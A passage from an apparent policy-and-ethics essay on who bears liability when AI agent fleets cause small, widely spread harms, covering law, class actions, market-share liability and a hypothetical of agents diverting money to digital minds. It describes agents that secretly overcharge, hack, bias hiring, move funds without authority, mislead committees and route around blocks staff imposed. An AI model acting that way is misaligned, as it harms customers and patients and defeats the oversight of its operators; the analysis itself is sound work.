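The proof requires a loop of influence that includes both people and machines, as when a doctor reviews a model's advice and the model adapts to her corrections. It also assumes that each machine acts partly as people want and partly on a policy of its own, that members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it, and that influences around the loop settle into a stable result.

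A machine's autonomy here is the product of two numbers between zero and one. The first measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any machine in such a loop, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed that figure either, so together the shares come to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to reach one. This is impossible if

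n(1 − Λ) < 1, or in other words Λ > 1 − 1/n.

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. At Λ = 0.7, each member can have a share of at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better audits don't help unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 invented groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether their model is consistent, not whether it describes any real system.

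The contradiction comes mostly from the Foreseeability Bound, which caps a person's responsibility for a harm at the probability they could foresee. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one sixth, so the bound limits his share of the responsibility to one sixth. Nobody else was involved, which leaves no one responsible for the other five sixths. The case has no loop and no AI, so it contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that groups without a loop can always divide responsibility acceptably. The division they propose works only if the contributors' foresight adds up to at least one, and here it adds up to one sixth.

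Completeness is also doubtful, because it relies on the same pie fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed total of responsibility to divide. Someone who rejects the fallacy can hold the gunman fully responsible, or each of two gunmen if they fire together.

We could learn little about OpenAI from the theorem even if its requirements were sound. The agents on the message board influenced one another, and the theorem doesn't cover loops made up only of machines. The model also assumes a fixed network in which influences die down, whereas the message board grew from one agent to about 1,200 in a few days. This mismatch would remain even if we counted the staff as part of a loop, on the grounds that they blocked some routes in early July and the agents then found others.

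A more basic problem is that the model includes people and machines but no firm that owns the machines. It assigns no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop, on the ground that nothing they do affects the outcomes within it. But OpenAI decided whether there would be any agents to form a loop, and could shut them all down. The model leaves out these decisions because it takes the network as given.

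If we include the firm in the analysis, the Foreseeability Bound hardly limits its responsibility. No agent could predict what 1,200 others would do, but in the earlier example, a company with 30,000 agents could foresee with a probability of 0.95 that at least one would start a message board. Its share of responsibility for that type of outcome could therefore be as high as 0.95. Tibebu and Shemtaga also concede that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. That would be a large concession for people connected only by their effects on one another, because one of them could have to answer for what the others did. It is a much smaller concession for a firm that trained and launched every agent in the group.

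## Laws and contracts that assign liability for AI agents

The law can make a company pay for a harm even when nobody is to blame, if somebody sues and can prove what the court requires. A California statute, a bill in the US Congress, an EU directive and one AI provider's contract terms each address who pays when an AI system causes harm. But none of the four is likely to make anyone pay for a five-dollar loss, however many people suffer it.

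### AB 316 and the plea of autonomy

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

AB 316 creates no new claim. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that Californians already had to pay for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. The argument for a responsibility gap relies both on the machine's autonomy and on the company's inability to foresee what the machine would do, and AB 316 rules out only the appeal to autonomy. A company whose agents broke into someone's servers could still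 argue that no reasonable company would have expected the break-in.

The billing company can hardly use that argument, because it can predict its yearly total closely. It still faces little legal risk, because hardly any of its customers will sue over $3.65. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. Families in such cases have a strong reason to sue.

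### A federal bill about hacking

In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either party.

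The bill addresses a weakness in the existing law, which requires intent. The Indian Express reports that law firms told clients no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in and no person meant it to. It is less clear whose recklessness would count under the bill. MeriTalk's summary attributes it to the agent, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". Hawley's version would be much easier to apply, since a court would not have to decide whether software can be reckless.

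The proposed legislation would not affect rounding up bills or preferring machine-written summaries, because neither is hacking. Even hacking can cause losses too small for a lawsuit. A private claimant under the existing Act needs at least $5,000 in loss, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Act counts losses to one or more persons within a year, so several victims may together reach that figure. But it expressly adds up losses from a related course of conduct against other computers only when the United States brings the case. If a fleet does $40 of damage to each of 10,000 computers, its operator therefore faces a greater legal risk from a federal prosecutor than from the owners.

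The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry.

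### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defect causes even if nobody proves carelessness. If a driverless car killed a cyclist, the family would have to show that the car's braking software was defective and that the defect caused the death. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape this liability to an injured person.

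The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage to property), violations of privacy, and discrimination, so the billing fleet's customers and the rejected job applicants can't claim under it. The new directive drops the old one's 500-euro minimum for property damage. If a fridge's software lets five euros' worth of milk spoil, the owner has a claim in principle, but is very unlikely to bring it.

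A firm that runs agents is not their manufacturer unless it substantially modifies them. The directive therefore makes developers liable for their choices but largely does not cover an operator's decision to run a million copies. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, which might have helped hold operators liable, but withdrew it in 2025.

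### Contracts and the moral crumple zone

Meta's new Commercial Terms, in effect since 30 October 2026, govern all business use of its products, from advertising to WhatsApp accounts. In them, Meta warns that its AI features may make mistakes and holds the business customer "solely responsible" for the risks, according to *Meta's New Commercial Terms* in the National Law Review. Customers can't negotiate, because continuing to use the products counts as acceptance. Separate terms for Meta's AI business agents require customers to indemnify Meta, which means paying its costs if somebody sues over what an agent did. An earlier version of the Commercial Terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, capped Meta's liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the past year.

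Other terms of service also make users responsible for their agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, used to describe agents as responsible for what they posted. Its terms now make users "solely responsible" for their agents, according to AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes its users responsible for all their "Inputs" and all "Actions".

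Such clauses are often reasonable. A user who tells an agent to send spam should be responsible for it, and the provider may have had no way of knowing. The clauses are harder to defend when the customer made no choice. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising agencies say Meta's Advantage+ tool adds links, translations and AI images to ads whose owners never opted in, and that one agency, Exverus, pulled live ads.

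The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots to deal with a situation they didn't understand. Public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice. Elish's crumple zones mostly arise from how people interpret accidents, whereas Meta's terms create one in advance and in writing, and the person in it bears financial losses rather than blame.

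For aggregate harm, the terms also split one large liability into many small ones. Suppose an advertising tool wrongly promises free delivery on behalf of 20,000 small shops, and 100 customers of each shop then pay an unexpected $5. The provider's one mistake led to losses of $10 million, but if the shops bear the whole risk, each shop owes $500, divided among 100 people. The customers never agreed to the provider's terms, so they may still be able to sue it directly, but an indemnity could then require the shops to reimburse the provider.

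### Five dollars from two million people

It may matter little to those customers whom they are allowed to sue. Together they have lost

$5 × 2,000,000 = $10,000,000,

and none of them has a case worth bringing alone. If a claim for a loss L has a probability p of success and costs c to bring, it pays only when

p × L > c.

For someone who faces $100 in fees and lost time and has an even chance of winning, suing makes financial sense only if the loss exceeds $200. If 2 million customers lose $5 each, even if one in 10,000 sues on principle and wins, the company pays 200 people a total of $1,000 and keeps the other $9,999,000.

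Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement fare after buying a ticket. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (Barnes Law, *AI Liability In Business Contracts*, 2026). The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The same reasoning would have applied if the mistake had instead cost every passenger C$5, but probably nobody would have had enough at stake to sue.

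Once a case reaches court, the number of victims can count heavily against the company. In a well-known formula from 1947, the American judge Learned Hand held that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm times its size. For N customers who each face the same risk, the comparison becomes

B < N × p × L.

Suppose the provider could have caught the false promise of free delivery with tests that cost $200,000. Nobody has to spend that much to save one customer $5, but across 2 million customers the tests cost ten cents each. A court that looked only at the transaction in front of it would wrongly find that the provider had taken reasonable care.

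Other victims have large losses but can't prove what caused them. If the fleet caused 3,650 of the year's 23,650 false credit entries, the chance that it caused any particular one is about 15 per cent, but the usual civil standard of proof requires more than 50 per cent.

### Class actions

A class action lets one claimant sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Judge Richard Posner explained the need for it in 2004: "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Two million claims of $5 add up to $10 million, which can support a team of lawyers. If the court awards the lawyers a quarter of that, each customer still gets $3.75, less the expense of sending it.

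To sue together, the customers must share a question that a court can answer for all of them at once. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together for discrimination in pay and promotion, largely because local managers had used their own discretion and nothing tied their decisions together. Customers of a fleet whose agents share a disposition do have a common question. The rounding rule is the same in every bill, so a court can examine it once. A common question is harder to show if the operator lets its customers configure the agents, as Workday says its customers do, or if the agents treat each person differently based on that person's data.

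Every member of the class must also have suffered a real loss. TransUnion, a credit bureau, wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party could recover damages in federal court for the false flags. By the same reasoning, someone with a false default on their credit report may have no federal claim if no lender has seen it yet, even though it is likely to cost them money later.

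Contracts can rule out class actions altogether. In another case from 2011, a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that AT&T could enforce a clause requiring them to arbitrate individually. AI providers use such clauses too. OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub included mandatory arbitration and a class-action waiver, and lawyers told Digiday that these provisions might cover claims from before a business signed up. In *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, Digiday reports that OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November 2026, but that the new version still requires businesses to give up some claims. These clauses bind only people who accepted them, so the owner of a crawled website who never accepted the crawler firm's terms can still join a class.

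Customers who win may still not be paid. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found in *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) that about 4 per cent of the people notified of a settlement filed a claim. At that rate, 80,000 of the 2 million customers would collect $400,000 in total. A billing company knows each customer's account, so it could credit everyone $5 without requiring a claim. Courts should require this where they can, and should not let unclaimed money go back to the defendant.

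### Market share and harms that show only in totals

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that a claimant must identify who harmed her. Judith Sindell attributed her cancer to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't tell whose tablets her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue several makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the tablets her mother took.

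At first sight this suits AI agents well. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the products they surveyed run on three families of models, so a claimant would need to sue only a few developers to cover most of the market. But DES tablets were interchangeable, and agents are not. Suppose company A's agents handle 80 per cent of payments and make one error in every 10 million, while company B's handle 20 per cent and make eight in every 10 million. By market share, A would pay 80 per cent of the damages. A's share of the errors is only

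(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8) = 1/3.

For AI agents, a court would therefore need to divide liability according to expected errors, which it can do only if someone has measured the error rates.

A deeper difference is that the victims of the false credit entries don't know whether any AI agent was involved, because 20,000 entries a year come from other sources. In Sindell's case, the court assumed at that stage that DES had caused her cancer, and the open question was which company had made the DES. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that when it is uncertain whether defendants caused a harm, they should pay each possible victim in proportion to the probability that they did. The following table compares his proposal with the usual rule, with 20,000 entries from other sources in both cases and a loss of $100,000 for each victim.

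| Entries the fleet caused | Actual harm | Paid if each victim must show "more likely than not" | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,650 of 23,650 | $365 million | Nothing | $365 million |
| 30,000 of 50,000 | $3 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |

Under the usual rule, the first fleet's operator pays nothing, and the second's pays for 20,000 entries its fleet did not cause. Proportional liability charges each operator for exactly the harm its fleet caused, which gives operators the right incentive to prevent errors, but it compensates people poorly. In the first case, all 23,650 people get about $15,400 each, including 20,000 whom the fleet never harmed, while each person it did harm is still about $84,600 short of full compensation.

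Proportional liability can also turn a large claim into a small one. For applicants who wrote their own applications, the chance that the software's tilt caused any particular loss was about 1 in 51. If a lost place is worth $5,000, the damages for each loss would be about $98. Claims of that size are too small to bring alone, so proportional liability would often need a class action to work.

### Suits by regulators

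A regulator can act even when no victim has enough at stake to sue. Since 1980 the FTC has held that a practice can cause substantial injury by doing a small harm to a large number of people. It acted against Orkin, a pest control company, for raising the fixed annual fees of more than 200,000 customers and collecting over $7 million. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a fleet of billing agents. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel in October 2026 that the agency's powers over unfair and deceptive practices cover companies that use AI, and that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

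Stopping a practice is easier than recovering the money, because in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's most direct way of obtaining refunds. Taking back the gain may also be too little to deter anyone. If a regulator catches only one such scheme in four, a company that gains $10 million and sometimes has to repay it still comes out well ahead. By a standard calculation in the economics of crime, the penalty must be at least the gain divided by the probability of getting caught:

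$10 million / 0.25 = $40 million.

Regulators also need access to the operator's data, since a harm that shows only in totals doesn't produce complaints. Even with the data, they can act only if the operator has broken a rule. Secretly rounding up a bill is deceptive, but software that slightly prefers machine-written summaries may not break any law.

Public enforcement also depends on who is in office. AP notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September 2026, six chief executives signed a voluntary accord with him under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal called this "morally binding" pledge unenforceable. States can act separately. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its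 chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's product is unacceptably risky.

### Chains of agents from several companies

All these remedies become harder to use when several companies' agents contribute to one loss. Suppose a user asks an agent from company X to order office supplies at the lowest price. X's agent chooses an agent from company Y to compare suppliers, and Y's agent chooses one from company Z to pay. Y's agent compares prices before fees, and Z's agent pays whatever total the checkout page shows. Each agent does what its maker intended, but the user pays $5 too much. No person chose this combination of agents, and it may never occur again.

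In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that current law doesn't fit such chains. Product liability has rules for a manufacturer that assembles components from other firms, but X never specified Y's agent or Z's. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, but this rule depends on somebody having authorised the conduct. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but they can't divide the damages without knowing what each contributed, and most agents leave no common record of what they passed to one another.

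She adds that AB 316 doesn't specify which company in the chain loses the defense that the AI acted autonomously. Read literally, the statute denies that defense to every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI at issue, so all three companies lose it for their own agents. But X could still argue that *Y's* agent caused the loss autonomously, and a court would have to decide whether X "used" an agent that X's own agent had picked. The statute also expressly allows all three companies to blame one another.

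The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems but doesn't itself provide compensation, has a similar weakness. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. Srinivasan writes that when an agent calls another company's tool while running, liability is spread among model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers, none of whom can see the whole chain. A deployer may not even know which agents acted for it, which adds to the usual difficulty of assigning responsibility among many parties, known as the problem of many hands.

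Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. In the office supplies example, the logs would show that X's agent asked for the lowest price and that Y's left out the fees. Two bills from 2026 include parts of this proposal. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have federal standards-setters write requirements for agent inventories and tamper-proof logs, according to Forkast. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve forensic records after certain incidents, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

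Companies have a reason not to keep such records voluntarily, since a good log mostly helps the people suing them. The rule in *Sindell* could reverse this incentive. If a court presumes that every firm in the market contributed to the harm unless it proves otherwise, a firm can use complete logs to clear itself and avoid paying damages.

Even a perfect log of a rejected job application shows only what happened, such as which model ranked it and when. It can't show whether an equally good applicant with a machine-written summary would have got the interview. Only a test with paired applications can show that. Harms that are visible only in aggregate therefore call for a duty to test as well as a duty to keep records, and a court or regulator must be able to repeat the test on the version of the model that was in use.

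### Who should pay, and the industry's objections

Srinivasan leaves open whether to make each company in a chain liable for the whole amount, divide liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Kolt's criterion helps to choose among these options. He would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm and has the resources to repair it.

Both parts of the criterion favor holding the provider liable for the tool that promised free delivery, because the provider could have tested the tool once for all 20,000 shops and can afford $10 million. Making the shops "solely responsible" meets neither part. In the office supplies example, X is best placed to require any agent it calls to include fees in its prices, which supports the presumption against the coordinating agent's developer.

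A small operator may be the only party able to see its agents misbehaving and switch them off, but it may have no money to compensate victims. If the developer has plenty of money, the law could let victims collect the full amount from it, even though it can't see the agents, and let it recover the operator's share afterwards. The law could also require operators to carry insurance. Keith reports that the October panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which sets up insurance and limits on liability for American nuclear plants. Experts noted that AI risks are hard to price, partly because different companies' systems may have the same vulnerabilities. An insurer covering a thousand operators that use the same model could face claims from all of them on the same day.

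Companies are likely to reply that they didn't intend the harm, took reasonable precautions and couldn't have foreseen what an agent would do, according to The Indian Express. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Trump has also argued that new restrictions could hinder technological development.

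The objection about foresight is weak against a steady error rate, for the same reason that Matthias's argument is. The economic objection is stronger than critics of the industry tend to admit. An agent may benefit strangers as well as harm them, for example by reporting errors in other firms' bills, and its operator can't charge them for that. If the operator has to pay for every small harm to strangers but earns nothing from the small benefits, it may withdraw agents that do more good than harm. This is a reason to limit liability to losses that a reasonable precaution would have prevented. The economic objection doesn't protect a company that kept $10 million because nobody would sue for $5, since that money came from its customers and created nothing of value.

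Keith's panellists thought liability was harder to establish when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and several parties modify it. The developer can't recall the model, may not know who runs it, and may be a university group with no money to pay damages. Kolt's criterion then points mostly to the operators, including any who run a million copies. But before publishing the model, the developer may have been able to remove a dangerous disposition from all the copies at once, which nobody can do afterwards.

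## Agents that divert resources from people to digital minds

The billing company could not point to any good use of its $365 million. A different fleet might take small sums from people and spend them on digital minds that gain far more than the people lose. This case is hypothetical, because nobody has established that any AI system has interests that matter morally. But if digital minds with such interests come to exist, the people behind the fleet could claim that taking the money did more good than harm.

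Suppose ten million agents handle payments for services such as home nursing, and each agent moves 2 cents a day from those services to computing for digital minds. In a year the fleet moves

10,000,000 × $0.02 × 365 = $73 million.

A $73 million loss spread evenly over 100 million people takes 73 cents from each, while the same loss spread over 10,000 patients takes $7,300 worth of care from each.

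### Whether trivial losses add up

Like the shopkeepers in the billing example, the patients suffer serious harm, while losing 73 cents seriously harms nobody. But philosophers disagree about whether 100 million such losses can together matter as much as the patients' losses. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's losses, think they can.

T. M. Scanlon disagrees. In his best-known example, a technician lies trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that they must free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's.

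Scanlon lets harms be added together when they are close enough in seriousness to the harm they are weighed against. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) defends a precise version of this idea. In his example, a health manager can either save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or prevent some number of lesser ailments. Voorhoeve thinks that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should come before saving the one life, but that no number of mild, day-long headaches should. He reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, in which 64 per cent gave the same two answers. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases, and only 4 per cent agreed with utilitarians that enough lesser ailments should take priority in both. Voorhoeve notes that the sample was not representative.

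To decide which claims count, Voorhoeve imagines being each person in turn and caring about that person's interests as much as morality permits. Someone facing paraplegia may use his own medicine on himself even if a stranger will die without it, so his claim counts against the stranger's life. Avoiding a headache wouldn't justify keeping the medicine, so headaches don't count, however many there are. By the same test, a person presumably may not keep 73 cents if giving it up would save a stranger from losing months of nursing. If the $73 million had to come from somewhere, it would therefore be better to spread the loss over 100 million people. But this only ranks the two losses. Voorhoeve discusses only natural harms with certain outcomes, and he doesn't claim that anyone may take 73 cents from people without their consent.

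Parfit objected to ignoring small losses. Suppose a community of just over a million people always chooses to give one person an extra year of life rather than give everyone else an extra minute. Once each person has had a turn, everyone has gained a year but missed just over a million minutes, or about two years. Everyone is about a year worse off than if the community had always chosen the minutes.

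This shows that the community should not choose the year every time, but it may not show that choosing it once is wrong. One dose of a painkiller can be safe although fifty would be fatal. But the doses are fatal because they interact, whereas one person's extra year is worth the same however many other people get one. A defender of the single choice therefore has to explain why repetition should matter. In practice, diversions are likely to be repeated. If a thousand companies ran fleets like this one, each person would lose $730 a year, and dismissing each fleet's 73 cents as trivial would mean dismissing the whole loss.

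A loss that looks evenly spread in the accounts may also fall mostly on a few people. Suppose the money comes from an ambulance service in which each station costs $2 million a year and saves one life. A cut of $73 million closes 36 stations, and 36 people die whom nobody can identify, though the average loss is still 73 cents a person. Whether the harm is serious therefore depends on what the money was buying.

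### Why digital minds could have strong claims

Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from any sacrifice that maximising total utility would require giving it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers may one day be able to build such beings, which would get more well-being than humans from the same resources. They call these beings super-beneficiaries, because "monster" is an insulting name for someone with great needs or an extraordinarily good life. The paper distinguishes them from super-patients, whose interests would count for more because they had a higher moral status than humans. Whether anything could have a higher status is controversial, but a super-beneficiary would not need one.

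One reason to expect super-beneficiaries is that digital minds may need fewer resources than people. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, so one might experience a thousand subjective years in a calendar year. Faster minds need more hardware, but at first the hardware cost may rise only roughly in proportion to speed.

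Digital minds could also have greater pleasures than people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made human pain more intense than human pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. An engineer could design a mind that felt pleasures as strong as the worst human pain and didn't get bored with them. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the engineer could instead give the mind wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

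Some of these arguments are weaker than others. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Shulman and Bostrom count fast reproduction as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. But a larger population may have more total well-being even if neither its members nor the group as a whole use resources more efficiently. The post also questions whether a mind that never tired of a pleasure would ever do anything else.

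Comparing how strongly different minds want things is even harder. If a utility function u correctly describes a mind's choices, so does 1,000u, because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves their order and relative spacing unchanged. Nobody can therefore tell from choices alone whether a digital mind wants something a thousand times as much as a person does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such comparisons need a further standard.

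On Voorhoeve's principle, it matters whether each digital mind gains a great deal or the total gain is large only because there are many minds. If the $73 million gives 73 billion minds a tenth of a cent's worth of mild pleasure each, those pleasures cannot outweigh even one patient's loss of nursing. Suppose instead that the money saves a million minds from deletion, at $73 each, and that each would go on to have a long and good life. If they have the same moral status as people, their claims are at least as strong as the patients', and there are a hundred of them for every patient. Shulman and Bostrom think such claims could be common, because a company might routinely delete minds that could have lived for centuries and run newer ones on the same hardware.

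### How people could lose without a violation of their rights

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people could lose a great deal to a utility monster even if everyone followed deontological rules, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Most deontological theories don't require people to give away everything they own, and they forbid others to take it. But people also depend on resources they don't own, such as state aid and unclaimed natural resources, and digital minds could have stronger claims to those.

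They give the example of a state that pays each of its 100 million people a basic income of $10,000 a year, or $1 trillion in total. If 9.9 billion digital minds then come into existence with an equal right to the payment, and the state divides the same budget equally, everyone gets $100, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a person. If the state instead spends each dollar where it does the most good, people fare even worse, because the money that keeps a person alive for one more day might sustain a digital mind for a year.

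*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many states pay disabled citizens more because they need more, and few people call this discrimination. If a person needs $10,000 a year and a digital mind needs $50, meeting every need would cost

100 million × $10,000 + 9.9 billion × $50 = $1.495 trillion.

The budget then covers about two-thirds of everyone's needs, and each person gets about $6,700 instead of $100, but only until the digital minds multiply again. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a state would have to favour humans, limit the reproduction of digital minds, or both. They note that limits on reproduction would normally infringe a basic liberty, but suggest that people would accept such limits on themselves if anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

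People could lose resources because of laws that treat all claimants fairly. The fleet's diversion of money from patients to digital minds is different because no one with authority over the money has compared the two groups' claims.

### The operator's money, public money and people's property

When the agents stop paying for a patient's nursing, they may be harming her or merely allowing her to come to harm. By McMahan's tests, withdrawing aid merely allows harm only if whoever withdraws the aid also supplied it, and the aid either still needed the supplier's support or had not yet started working.

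Philippa Foot distinguished between a harmful sequence "that we originate" and "one that we allow to continue", as quoted in Woollard's overview, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Someone does harm by starting a harmful sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have ended. Failing to stop a sequence, or removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, counts as allowing harm. A fleet that ends a patient's nursing care didn't start the illness, so on the usual reading of Foot it only allows the illness to continue.

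The two accounts give these verdicts:

| Source of the money | Who moves it | McMahan | Foot, on the usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's profits, paid out weekly | Agents with the operator's authority | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| A public nursing budget | The legislature, by open vote | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| A public nursing budget | A contractor's agents, without authority | Does harm | Allows harm |
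| People's own savings | Agents without the owners' consent | Does harm | Does harm |

An operator that pays for nursing out of its own profits may redirect that money to digital minds without doing harm, though if patients gave up other help because they relied on the operator, it should at least have warned them. In a similar example from Warren Quinn, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man lets the neighbour die but does not kill him. However, if the operator has already paid a clinic for a year of care and the visits have begun, taking the money back does harm, because by McMahan's tests that aid is complete and working.

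The operator's ownership of the money doesn't justify the agents moving it without permission. McMahan allows that one person can end aid on another's behalf, as when a second firefighter moves a net that a colleague set up. But agents that divert the operator's gifts against its wishes aren't acting on its behalf, and they wrong the operator as well as the patients.

A contractor that only administers payments from a public budget supplied none of the aid, so on McMahan's account, its agents are like the enemy who removes the firefighter's net. Samuel Rickless, who counts all such removals as allowing harm, thinks the enemy's malice distorts people's judgment of that case. He imagines a passer-by with no malice who moves the net from under one falling person to catch five others, and he thinks the passer-by only allows the one to die. If he is right, agents that move money from a few patients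 to many digital minds may only allow the patients' loss, even though nobody authorised the transfer.

The comparison between the net and the budget is weak, however. A rescue net is there for anyone who falls, so the passer-by uses it for its purpose, but the legislature voted the money for nursing. Timothy Hall puts cases like this in a separate category, "denials of resources", and argues that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. That seems the better way to judge the contractor. The patients have a claim to the money under the state's rules. However much the digital minds need it, they have no claim unless the legislature gives them one.

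An agent that only gives advice is harder to classify. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay that questions the distinction between doing and allowing harm, mentions someone who comments on a grant application that would otherwise have been approved. If an agent openly advises a budget committee to fund digital minds instead of nursing, and the committee agrees, the committee has ended the aid. But if the agent misleads the committee, its action seems little different from moving the money itself.

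Taking 2 cents a day from people's savings counts as doing harm on both Foot's and Woollard's accounts, even though each person loses only 73 cents a year. The agents aren't withdrawing aid, because nobody was giving these people any. Foot's account has more trouble with possessions that protect their owner. Suppose the agents sell insulin that a diabetic woman has already bought. On the usual reading of Foot, the diabetes harms her and the agents only remove a barrier to that harm, which is hard to believe. Woollard avoids this result by treating the removal of a barrier as part of the harmful sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she has also argued that Foot never meant to class every removal of a barrier as allowing harm.

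### Where the preference came from

The agents' reason for favouring digital minds has made no difference so far, but it does affect what the fleet's developers and operators are responsible for.

If the developer gave the agents a preference for diverting resources to digital minds and hid it from the operators who bought them, the developer is diverting those resources through the agents, just as a car maker acts through a braking rule it intended. If the money came from the operators' own profits, the operators are among the victims. If the developer advertised the preference and an operator bought the agents for that reason, the operator has chosen the diversion too and can't blame the developer for supplying agents that do it.

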